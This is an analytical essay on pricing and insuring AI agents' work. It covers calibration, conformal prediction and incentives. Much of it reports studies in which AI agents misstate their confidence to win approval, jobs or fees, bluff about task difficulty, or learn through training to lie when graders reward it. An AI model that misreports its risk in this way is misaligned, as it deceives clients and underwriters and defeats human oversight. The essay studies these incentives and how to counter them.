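An underwriter can use past results to correct the agent's estimates instead of training the agent. Suppose jobs that the agent rated at 90% have succeeded 60% of the time. For a job that would cause a $1,000 loss if it failed, the underwriter treats a 90% rating as 60% and charges a fair premium of $400. If such jobs now succeed only 30% of the time, the expected payout is $700, and the underwriter loses $300 per policy on average.

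This can happen without any change in the agent. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of success both for routine migrations, which succeed 80% of the time, and for migrations of old, undocumented databases, which succeed 20% of the time. If four of every six jobs are routine, the overall success rate is 60%, so the 90% estimate is corrected to 60%. If only one in six jobs is routine, the overall rate drops to 30%. The corrected figure no longer holds because it was an average for the old mix and didn't describe either kind of job.

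A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks behind an estimate and the tasks it is later applied to. *CALIBER* cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019) for the finding that confidence estimates can be reliable on familiar data and unreliable after such a shift. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of the word "true" as a measure of confidence. An underwriter can collect this number for any new question, but still needs past outcomes to find out what failure rate it implies.

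The size and even the direction of the correction can depend on how hard the task is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested 11 models and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A discount learned on hard tasks would therefore make estimates for the easiest ones worse. Claude Opus 4.5 was likewise overconfident on the harder software repairs and underconfident on the easier ones.

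Correcting a model's confidence estimates can make them worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how often a model's answers agree with one another. One version, which also used the probabilities the model gave to its words, was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. Another version held up much better, with an average calibration error of 0.08 across shifts in language, against 0.14 for the raw probabilities.

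### Changes in the task, the agent and the choice of jobs

When the type of task changes, the ranking can survive even if the probabilities are wrong, as it did for RLCR. An underwriter could then reset the overall level with a small number of new results. But the ranking can also fail. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, on biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration. Rescaling can't repair forecasts like these, or like Flat's, because they don't separate likely successes from likely failures.

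Training a correction on varied tasks may help it work on unfamiliar ones. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a simple formula to combine 48 measurements of how the probabilities behind an agent's words change during a run. A version trained on several kinds of task had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of tool-using tasks that were not in its training data.

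On one very difficult exam, though, Zhang and colleagues' formula cut the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. The formula also needs a record of the completed run, so it could help a client decide whether to accept the work but couldn't be used to set the original quote.

The agent can change while the tasks stay the same, for example when the operator installs a new model. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a separate program that monitors a coding agent and predicts the outcome once the program is at least 95% confident. For each of ten models, Cao trained the program on the other nine and tested it on the one left out.

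On average, the program's predictions of success were only 2 points too confident. But for GPT-5 mini, it gave an average 97% chance of success to runs that succeeded 78% of the time. An underwriter that set its premium using the 97% figure would charge about a seventh of the fair amount. Adjusting for GPT-5 mini's overall success rate reduced the gap from 19 points to 14. Cao could make that adjustment only because the success rate was already known, which it wouldn't be for a new agent.

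Errors this large were limited to a few combinations of model and prediction, so most changes of agent may do little harm, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will. Cao could not check the GPT-5 mini result on a second benchmark because the program's confidence there was never high enough to predict success for that model.

Methods that use a model's internal activity may be especially sensitive to replacing the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of three small coding models to predict success. These predictions ranked runs better than the models' outputs did in all nine combinations of model and task type. But they fitted and tested each predictor on the same model and type of task. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a simpler predictor of this kind had a calibration error of 0.10 on familiar questions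 and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training a separate companion to estimate confidence. A companion trained on mathematics also worked on factual questions and, in many cases, with other models. Results were less consistent for models with a lot of RLCR training, perhaps because it changes their internal workings more.

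Adverse selection can change which jobs reach the underwriter, even when the agent and the supply of tasks stay the same. Of the six migrations that the agent rated at 90%, four are routine, with a fair premium of $200 each, and two are on old databases, with a fair premium of $800 each. At a flat premium of $400, an operator that can tell them apart will insure only the two on old databases. The underwriter's expected payout per policy is then $800, twice the $400 it would be if all six were insured.

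Competitive bidding also affects which jobs an agent gets, because an agent that underestimates a job's risk is more likely to quote the lowest price and win (the winner's curse). An underwriter that learned its correction on assigned jobs would then apply it to jobs won through optimism. No published test appears to measure how much calibration worsens when agents choose which jobs to quote. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about the open conjectures it had picked.

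### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin of safety, even if the original forecasts are poor. Suppose an operator has records of 99 jobs and divides the actual token cost of each by the agent's forecast. The operator sorts these ratios from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 6. For the next job, the operator multiplies the agent's forecast by 6 and treats the result as an upper limit.

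If the new job is comparable to the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old ratio, so the limit holds 90% of the time. A bad forecaster gets a higher limit, but it holds just as often.

For questions with several possible answers, the method produces a set of answers. It measures how poorly the model rated the correct answer on past questions, then chooses a cut-off that would have included the correct answer on 90% of them. On a new question, it keeps every answer that meets the cut-off. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains models to produce a similar list of the answers they rate most likely, with a confidence for each, but the list isn't guaranteed to include the right answer a fixed share of the time.

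The guarantee requires the old and new jobs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Failures recorded before a software upgrade aren't exchangeable with jobs run after it. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all jobs, so a 90% limit could hold on every routine migration and fail on most of the difficult ones.

Setting a reliable limit on rare losses takes a long record of past jobs. A limit that holds 99.5% of the time, missing only risks as rare as the boat firm's 0.5% chance of losing data, needs at least 199 past jobs, and one that holds 99.9% of the time needs at least 999.

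In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues, three of whom work at the reinsurer Munich Re, tested what happens when the condition fails. They set the cut-off on exam questions in one subject and applied it to another, using 16 open-weight models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The resulting sets of answers should have included the right one 90% of the time. Every model's sets fell well short of that on some pairs, and several models' sets fell short on more than half.

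### What reweighting can repair

An underwriter can sometimes adapt an old record to new work by giving more weight to the past jobs that resemble it. In the migration example, difficult jobs went from a third of the total to five sixths, so each difficult job in the record should count 2.5 times. Routine jobs went from two thirds to one sixth, so each should count a quarter as much. The reweighted success rate is

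(2/3 × 0.25 × 80%) + (1/3 × 2.5 × 20%) = 30%.

The underwriter can now charge the correct average premium of $700 before seeing any new results. The calculation works only if the underwriter can tell the two kinds of job apart and each kind still succeeds as often as before.

Reweighting also needs enough relevant jobs in the record. A standard measure of the information in a weighted record is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If the underwriter has 600 past jobs, of which 200 are difficult, the reweighted record contains as much information as about 282 equally weighted jobs. If only six of the 600 are difficult, that number falls to about nine. If none are, no set of weights can show the outcomes of difficult jobs.

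Real tasks don't come labelled "routine" or "difficult", so Lin and colleagues convert each question into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. They give more weight to old questions that the classifier scores as similar to the new ones. This improved median coverage for all 16 models, mainly on the pairs of subjects where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short. The sets also became somewhat larger, because the old record is less relevant to the new questions.

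The method needs a batch of the new questions but not their answers, so an underwriter could use it on job descriptions before any work begins. However, Lin and colleagues' guarantee is 90% minus an allowance for how much the model's pattern of errors changes on the new questions, and measuring that allowance requires the answers. If two jobs have similar descriptions but one involves a database with hidden faults, the classifier will treat them alike. It also can't detect an operator's private reasons for insuring one job and not the other.

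Reweighting can't correct for a change in the agent's behavior when the tasks stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a model that developers calibrate while it answers alone, then deploy where it can read other agents' answers. Those answers can sway it, which invalidates the guarantee. The questions haven't changed, so a method that compares old questions with new ones would leave every weight at 1. An adversary could cause this shift in behavior by controlling what the other agents write.

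### Detecting a shift and starting again

An operator can sometimes detect unreliable forecasts before learning any outcomes. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) set a cut-off on one collection of network traffic and applied it to another. Two of the models still classified 77% to 78% of the new cases correctly, but their conformal sets, which contain the answers that pass the cut-off, never included the right one. The models had been very confident on the original data, so the cut-off was strict, and almost no answer passed it on the new data. Across all 12 combinations tested, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. Under a 90% guarantee, at most 10% should be empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem by counting the empty sets.

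Agents that remain confident after a shift give no such warning, so the underwriter has to wait for results. If jobs rated at 90% used to succeed 60% of the time, three successes in ten would be weak evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in 18. Six successes in twenty would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a result at least that bad only about one time in 150. By then, an underwriter charging $400 per job for a $700 risk would expect to have lost $6,000, but it could use the recent jobs to set a new premium.

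For rare disasters, waiting for results takes far too long. If the boat firm's risk of losing data doubled from 0.5% to 1%, an underwriter would expect ten losses in a thousand jobs instead of five. Even if the risk stayed at 0.5%, ten or more losses would occur by chance about 3% of the time. An operator that regularly replaces its model may never complete a thousand comparable jobs with the same agent.

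## When does an agent gain by misstating its risk?

A client or an underwriter uses a quote to make a decision, and the operator usually cares what they decide. A proper scoring rule then no longer guarantees honesty, because the operator may gain more by influencing the decision than it loses in score by misreporting the risk.

Whether an agent gains by understating or overstating its risk depends on the decision the estimate will inform. Understating the risk can win the job, let the agent work unsupervised or reduce a premium. Overstating it can justify a higher fee when there are no rivals, or persuade the client to buy more cover, which helps the operator if the insurance pays for damage the operator would otherwise owe. If the client judges agents by whether they beat their own forecasts, overstating the risk also makes the forecast easier to beat. An operator may want to give the client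 a high figure and the underwriter a low one for the same job.

Banks offer a human parallel, because regulators let many large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and require less capital when the estimates are low. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* compares banks that lent jointly to the same borrowers. Those with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. Differences in the loans can't explain the gap, since the banks were rating the same ones. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a similar pattern in trading. After a bank's capital fell, it exceeded its own reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter.

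### How far a premium bends a report

For a premium, it is easier to work with the chance of failure. Let p be the agent's true belief about the chance of a covered loss, and r the chance it reports. Suppose the operator buys the cover itself and pays a premium of r × L, where L is the size of the loss. It is also paid by a Brier score with weight k, so a false report costs it an average of k(r − p)². Leaving out amounts that don't depend on the report, the operator expects

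−k(r − p)² − rL.

The slope of this expression is −2k(r − p) − L. Setting it to zero gives the most profitable report:

r = p − L/(2k).

With a loss of $100 and a weight of $100 on the score, the agent does best by reporting a risk 50 percentage points below what it believes, or zero if it believes the risk is under 50%. An agent that believes the risk is 20% therefore reports zero. Reducing the understatement to 5 points requires a weight of $1,000, ten times the loss. The agent then reports 15%, which saves its operator $5 on the premium and costs $2.50 on the score. The saving is at least twice the cost at any weight, so a heavier weight reduces the understatement but never makes an honest report the best choice.

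Rare losses need much larger weights. For the boat firm's 0.5% risk of a $5,000 loss, the agent reports zero unless the weight exceeds $500,000. Keeping the error to a tenth of the true risk requires a weight of $5 million.

But the distortion is easy to undo because it is the same size for every belief. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that when an outside benefit changes linearly with the report, a Brier-scored agent shifts all its reports by the same constant, which an underwriter can add back. With the $1,000 weight, the underwriter would read 15% as 20%. The operator can't profit by lying more in response, because the correction adds the same amount to every premium and each further point off the report still saves $1. The correction fails when reports reach zero, because risks of 1% and 4% are then both reported as 0%. It also fails if the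 underwriter misjudges what the operator gains from a lower premium, for instance because the client pays part of it.

A logarithmic score works better for small risks. With weight k, an agent that believes the risk is a small p reports roughly p/(1 + L/k), which is too low by a fixed proportion but never zero. At a weight of $5,000, the boat firm's agent would report about 0.25%, which the underwriter would double. But if the data were then lost, the operator would owe about $30,000 under the score, so the incentive works only on operators that could pay that much.

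### Reporting just enough to be approved

Suppose the boat firm lets the agent run the migration alone if its stated chance of success is high enough, and otherwise calls in a programmer. In May 2026, Lovén and colleagues analyzed this kind of arrangement. With p and r now standing for chances of success again, they give the agent the payoff

w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

S is a proper score, q(r) is the probability that the client approves a report of r, and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much the agent gains from accuracy and from acting alone. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) had already modeled the general problem, in which an expert is scored on a forecast and also has a stake in the decision it leads to.

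If the chance of approval changes smoothly with the report, the most profitable report under a Brier score is approximately

r = p + (w_A × R / 2w_C) × q′(p),

where q′ is the slope of the approval rule. If higher reports are more likely to be approved, the slope is positive and the agent inflates its chance of success. If lower reports were favored, it would deflate it by the same formula. Say the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a report of 50% to certainty at 100%, which is a slope of 2. If approval is worth 10 cents and the score has a weight of $1, an agent that believes its chance is 70% reports 80%.

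With a sharp threshold, r_min, a slightly higher report gains nothing unless it reaches the threshold. An agent below it therefore either tells the truth or reports exactly r_min. It inflates when

w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)².

If an agent has a 70% chance of success and the threshold is 90%, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. With a $1 weight on the score, the agent lies if approval is worth more than 4 cents. If approval is worth 10 cents, every agent that puts its chance between about 58% and 90% will report 90%. A weight of $2.50 would be enough to keep the 70% agent honest, but an agent at 89% has to overstate its chance by only 1 percentage point, and deterring it would take a weight of $1,000.

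### Setting the threshold too high on purpose

A client that expects this inflation can allow for it. Suppose the boat firm is happy to approve any job with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 4 cents. If it sets the threshold at 90%, agents above 70% find it worthwhile to report 90% and agents below 70% don't. The firm approves exactly the jobs it would have approved if it could see the agents' beliefs. In general, if p_min is the lowest chance the client would accept, the right threshold under a Brier score is

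p_min + √(w_A × R / w_C).

Lovén and Tarkoma show that every strictly proper score has such a threshold as long as approval isn't worth too much, and that the client doesn't need to know how common good and bad jobs are. But it does need to know what approval is worth to the operator relative to the score. If approval is worth more on some jobs than on others, a single threshold may not sort them correctly.

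The threshold also can't exceed 100%, so if the client wants at least a 90% chance of success and approval is worth 10 cents to the agent, the weight on the score has to be at least $10. At a weight of $1, some agents with less than a 90% chance would gain by reporting 100%. The client could make that lie unprofitable by approving only one in ten reports of 100%, chosen at random, but it would then send most of the good jobs to a programmer.

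A threshold set this way doesn't help the underwriter. With approval worth 4 cents, the agent reports 90% for every job it believes has a 70% to 90% chance of success, and no formula can separate those jobs using the report alone. If the agent's beliefs are spread evenly over that range, the average chance of failure is 20%, so an underwriter that takes the report literally charges half the fair premium. It could learn the true average from past results, but it would still charge the same for jobs at 70% and 89%, which can lead to adverse selection.

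The client can't avoid the problem with a gentler approval rule. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a rule whose approval probability is linear in the reported risk never sorts jobs correctly. In their model, honesty remains the agent's best policy only if the rule ignores the report. A client that uses the report to decide which jobs to approve therefore gives the agent an incentive to misstate it.

### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

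Lovén and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always be helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. In their terms, a helpful agent chooses the action with the highest reward on every task, a calibrated agent reports its true chance of success on each task, and an autonomous agent gets the client's approval for everything it proposes. To prove their conclusion, they consider a task whose best action has a chance of success below the client's approval threshold. If the agent reports that chance honestly, the client rejects the action, so the agent isn't fully autonomous.

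Any two of the three are possible. The boat firm's agent has a 70% chance of success and needs 90% to go ahead without a programmer. It could report 70% and wait, falsely report 90% and go ahead, or propose something safer but less useful, such as keeping the phone numbers in a separate new table, and honestly report 95%.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success, that the client doesn't, and that some tasks fall below the threshold. It covers a single decision in which the agent has no reputation to protect. The third combination also requires a safe alternative. The impossibility alone is nearly true by definition, since a rule that blocks risky work has to block some risky work. The payoff inequality is more informative because it predicts when an agent will misstate its risk to get around the rule.

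The assumption that the agent knows its chances is doubtful, because current agents are overconfident about software repairs. An agent that sincerely believes it has a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 70% gets its approval without lying, and putting more weight on the score won't stop it.

### Passing a calibration audit

The theorem's version of calibration is stricter than the one auditors usually measure. Suppose three of every four jobs have a 96% chance of success and the fourth has a 72% chance. An agent that reports 90% for every job has an expected calibration error of zero, because 90% of the jobs succeed. All four jobs also meet a 90% threshold, including the one that should have gone to a programmer. The agent knows which job is risky, but its forecasts are the same as Flat's.

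Lovén and colleagues point out that their impossibility result no longer holds under the weaker, frequency-based definition for this reason. The agent in the example is maximally helpful, fully autonomous and well calibrated, but its reports carry no information about any particular job. Measuring discrimination would expose the problem, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was withholding information or had none. At a weight of $1, the Brier score penalizes the pooled reports by only about 1 cent per job, while an approval is worth 10 cents.

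### How many jobs it takes to catch a lie

When an agent inflates its reports overall, the client can compare them with the share of jobs that succeed. By a formula from Lovén and colleagues, the number of outcomes that is enough to detect inflation of size Δ is

2 × ln(1/error rate) / Δ².

With a 5% limit on both false accusations and missed lies, about 150 jobs are enough to detect a success rate inflated by 20 percentage points, 600 for 10 points and 2,400 for 5 points. Detecting half the inflation takes four times as many jobs because random variation in a success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of jobs. Lovén and colleagues also prove that no test can improve on this relationship, except for reports close to 0% or 100%.

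The formula is deliberately cautious because it has to work for any reported probability. A standard calculation puts the number of jobs needed to tell a true success rate of 70% from a reported 90% at about 40. Claims of certainty are even easier to check. If an agent reports 100% but succeeds 80% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of its first 14 jobs will fail.

Lies are harder for underwriters to detect, because the ones that matter to them are small in absolute terms. If an agent reports the boat firm's 0.5% risk of data loss as 0.25%, detecting the lie with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates takes roughly 6,300 jobs. Over those jobs, an underwriter that charged $12.50 to cover each $25 expected loss would expect to lose about $79,000.

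Even a long enough record shows only that the reports were too high, since sincere overconfidence would leave the same one.

### Picking the answers that pay

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They gave it 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and collected 32 answers to each task in each of five runs. They first asked the model to state its confidence, but it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. They then switched to measuring confidence by the average probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer.

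A program then looked at between 1 and 32 of the answers to each task and picked the one with the highest payoff. The payoff was a Brier score, calculated from the known correct answer, plus a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold. Lovén and colleagues varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed, which gave 540 configurations.

With no bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. Adding the largest bonus raised the penalty by 41%. As the theory predicts, the confidence of selected answers clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a 70% threshold, 66% of selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% of single answers. Confidence inflation grew with the bonus and leveled off once the bonus had as much weight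 as accuracy.

These patterns disappeared when the program picked answers at random. Inflation was also concentrated on tasks below the threshold, as predicted, but the same happened under random picking, so this concentration mostly reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks. Two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, passed the same five statistical tests as Qwen, though the link between the bonus and inflation was weaker. Lovén and colleagues revised two of the tests after they first set the protocol, and they archived both versions.

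Qwen had nothing to gain in this experiment. It was never shown the payoff, and no training changed its behavior. The result follows partly from the set-up, since a program rewarded for confidence above 70% will pick confident answers if there are any. The experiment also shows that ordinary variation between a model's answers produces enough of them. Even with a model that never lies, an operator could therefore misreport risk by asking its agent for 32 quotes and submitting the most profitable one.

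Such an operator couldn't copy the program exactly, because the program used the correct answers, which nobody has before a job. When Lovén and colleagues replaced them with the model's own confidence, the selected confidence averaged 96%, far above the 70% threshold, and the Brier penalty was much higher.

### Would training teach an agent to lie?

Selecting from finished answers can't show what a model would learn if training rewarded approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a training step that starts from honest reports pushes them upward. But when the threshold is sharp, a small exaggeration makes the report less accurate and gains nothing. A model that only tries reports close to its honest one may therefore never discover that a larger exaggeration would be rewarded.

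*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides evidence from training small models. In one task, the models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. A model shown a buggy program was therefore certain to be rewarded for falsely answering "correct", but was rewarded for the honest answer only as often as it could find such an input.

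Comparing average payoffs predicted the results quite well, both here and on logic puzzles and school mathematics. When the honest answer was worth more than the bluff at the start of training, no run ended with a model that almost always bluffed. When it was worth less, the models usually learned to bluff. The exceptions were some runs just below the break-even point, where the models got better at the honest task quickly enough for honesty to become worth more than bluffing. Rewarding honesty too much caused the opposite error. When the honest answer was worth three times the bluff, two models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

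Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the bluffing models could still tell which answers were right. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple detector fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still read the right answer afterward, so the model had kept the information but stopped reporting it. These were yes-or-no verdicts from small models, so the result may not carry over to stated probabilities. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late training version of a model in OpenAI's o3 line was also more willing to lie when it believed its grader rewarded lying.

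### Enforcing honesty in advance

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, commitment and role separation. Under commitment, the client fixes a list of permitted jobs and actions beforehand. The agent works alone only if the job is on the list and its chance of success clears the threshold. It hands everything else to a trusted person or a more capable system, and always reports honestly. The agent is then helpful and calibrated, but gives up some autonomy.

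The last requirement is the weak one, because Lovén and colleagues assume that some mechanism blocks any departure from the policy. The client can't see the agent's belief, so it can't tell a false report of 90% from a true one. Catching the lie afterward would take dozens or hundreds of jobs. A promise from the operator doesn't help either, since lying is still profitable at the time of the report.

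The list itself is easier to enforce. The boat firm can refuse write access to its live database unless a programmer is present. Because the agent's report then has no effect on whether it may proceed, a scoring rule can again make honest reporting the agent's best strategy. But the firm then treats an easy migration the same as a dangerous one, and the arrangement provides no protection if the programmer approves everything without looking.

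### Separating the estimator from the party that profits

Under role separation, one part of the system does the work and another, the critic, estimates the chance of success. Developers train the critic only for accuracy, so it gains nothing when the client approves a job. Lovén and colleagues show that the critic then does best by reporting honestly, even without enforcement, provided it has all the information the working agent has about the chance of success.

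Using a separate estimator can improve accuracy even when nobody has a motive to lie. When Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate code they had written, ratings made in a new conversation separated working code from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code later in the conversation in which it wrote the code, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. But a new conversation doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. When Kaddour and colleagues had fresh copies of a model review repairs, the copies did little better than chance.

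An operator that judges a critic by its Brier score could easily miss errors that change which jobs are approved. If the critic's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025, but any job within about 5 points of the approval threshold can end up on the wrong side.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes one way to give a critic the working agent's information. Developers train an honest reporter as a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's model. They switch these weights off while the model works, so training the reporter can't change how the model does its job. The reporter can draw on the same model, but it may not extract everything the model knows.

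If the operator chooses the critic, it still has a motive to inflate the quote, and it can do so even when every critic reports what it believes. It can ask several critics and submit only the highest estimate, or keep using whichever critic tends to give the highest figures.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same power over their pollution auditors, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The selected confidence in Lovén's experiment similarly clustered on the approved side of a threshold.

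For some of the plants, the researchers changed who controlled the auditor. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

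The experiment is good evidence that an estimator's independence can be restored, but it changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it doesn't show that independence alone would have been enough. The checks would also be harder to apply to agents. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can measure whether a migration had a 90% chance of success. Someone checking a critic has to compare its figure with another estimate, or wait for the results of many jobs.

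## Do AI agents misreport when it pays?

Models overestimate their success on software repairs even when nothing depends on their forecasts, so overconfidence alone isn't evidence of misreporting. A better test is to change only how the agent is rewarded for its report, keeping the task and the agent's information fixed, and see whether the report changes.

### Separating strategy from error

In the boat firm's case, a researcher could show the same database to two groups of 50 copies of the agent, telling the first group that nobody will act on their forecasts and the second that a high forecast wins the job. A mistaken agent would make the same mistake in both groups, while a strategic one would forecast higher in the second. But talk of winning might make any model sound more confident, so the researcher should tell a third group that it will be rewarded for a low forecast, perhaps through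 a bonus for beating it. An agent that responds to the payoff will then lower its forecast.

Forecasts also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the same fixed answers again, using reworded prompts with the same meaning, and the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Detecting an effect of payoffs despite this noise doesn't take many forecasts. If forecasts vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, 50 under each payoff condition are enough to detect a 5-point shift. Detecting an exaggeration of the same size by comparing forecasts with results could take about 2,400 finished jobs.

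The researcher should also keep the agent from redoing the task under each payoff. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising confident brevity instead of caution can change how often a model gives confident wrong answers to equally hard questions. If both the answer and the confidence change, the researcher can't easily tell which one the incentive affected.

Training can produce a self-serving bias even in a model that never compares payoffs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests reward bluffing because a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost three and admitting ignorance scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. A model that developers train or select on tests without such a penalty may learn to sound confident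 in everything it says, including its price quotes, and changing the payoff wouldn't expose this habit.

### When confidence decides who gets the work

Two experiments from October 2026 come close to the test with fixed information. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents compete for two slots to supply documents for each of 200 web searches. The agents ran on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models. The researchers kept each agent's documents, evidence and first confidence estimate fixed across three different payoffs, and asked for a final estimate under each.

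| What the final estimate could earn | Change in average confidence | Agents below the cut-off that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | 0% |
| A reward for being selected | +21.8 points | 95.8% |
| The same reward plus a Brier score | +7.0 points | 51.6% |

The baseline matters because just asking again changed the estimates by an average of 18.5 points, up or down. Ignorance can't explain the further rise of 21.8 points, since the evidence stayed the same. Using the Brier score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of the excluded agents were still above the cut-off, as expected from the theory of approval thresholds.

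Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a table showing the average payoff of every report they could make, without marking the best one. When both the selection reward and the Brier score applied, 75.3% of excluded agents moved above the cut-off. Seeing the payoffs seems to have made the agents more strategic, though the versions with and without the table also differed in which reports they allowed.

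In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told the agent its chance of success, so a wrong report couldn't be due to ignorance. In their game, a client can pay the agent 0.10 to attempt a task worth 1, or do it herself at a cost of 0.50. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, and it collects the fee even if it fails. The client can't see how hard the task is, only which of the two chances the agent reports. If she delegates, she also sees the result, which may affect whether she hires the agent in a second round.

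In about 4,000 trials, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reported an 85% chance of success on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. If half of all tasks are easy, only about 60% of the jobs reported at 85% would succeed. At that rate, the client would do just as well doing the work herself.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that the false reports reduce a trusting client's gain by 68% compared with honest reports. A client who knew exactly how often the model reported falsely could avoid only 29% of that loss, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were false.

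The model seems to have bluffed for the money. Before choosing between the two reports, it had to write down how much it expected to earn from each. When the amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher amount 95% of the time. Its bluffing rate was also 15 points higher when the immediate fee counted for more and the next round for less. But it bluffed on nearly half of the hard tasks even when its reputation was so poor that, according to the theory, no report would get it hired.

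In a second test, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When the researchers asked plainly, its average confidence was 9.6 points above its accuracy. In the game, the gap was 19.2 points. The model's answers also became less accurate in the game, so inflated reports don't account for the whole increase. Its confidence became a weaker guide to which answers were right, which may matter more to an underwriter. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9 in the game.

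Agents with a motive to exaggerate don't always do so. In *EAIR* (2026), agents competed to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year by rating their own ability. The agent with an incentive to win rated itself almost exactly right, while one set up to be honest overrated itself by an average of 0.148. Adding a round of competitive bidding made the bids more assertive in 12 of 30 runs, but the wrong reviewer won 16.7 percentage points less often with this round, a difference that could be due to chance.

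### Honest lists and dishonest repairs

Economists have long studied honesty in matching mechanisms, which use ranked lists to assign pupils to schools or job seekers to employers. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino repeated such experiments with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (June 2026). Each market had five applicants and five places. The prompt gave each applicant the rules, its true ranking of the places and everyone else's preferences. The applicant then submitted a list, which the researchers counted as truthful only if it matched the true ranking exactly. They ran 100 markets for each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and story (jobs, high schools or nurseries).

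Only some of these mechanisms reward lying. Under the Boston mechanism, each school permanently accepts its best applicants from those who ranked it first, then moves on to those who ranked it second. A pupil rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full, so the pupil can sometimes do better by listing the second choice first. Under deferred acceptance, every place stays provisional until the end. A pupil rejected by the first school competes for the second as if it had been first on the list, so a false list doesn't help. An efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards a false list. Lying can't help in random serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in a random order.

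| Mechanism | Can a false list pay? | Truthful lists, models | Truthful lists, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows cover the preferences for which a false list could help under the efficiency-adjusted version. The figures for people in those rows come from an earlier experiment whose instructions Hoshino and colleagues reused. People were less truthful under the mechanism where lying was useless than under the one where it could help. The models did the opposite, in line with the incentives. Truthful lists were by far the rarest under the Boston mechanism, where lying often got the models a better place.

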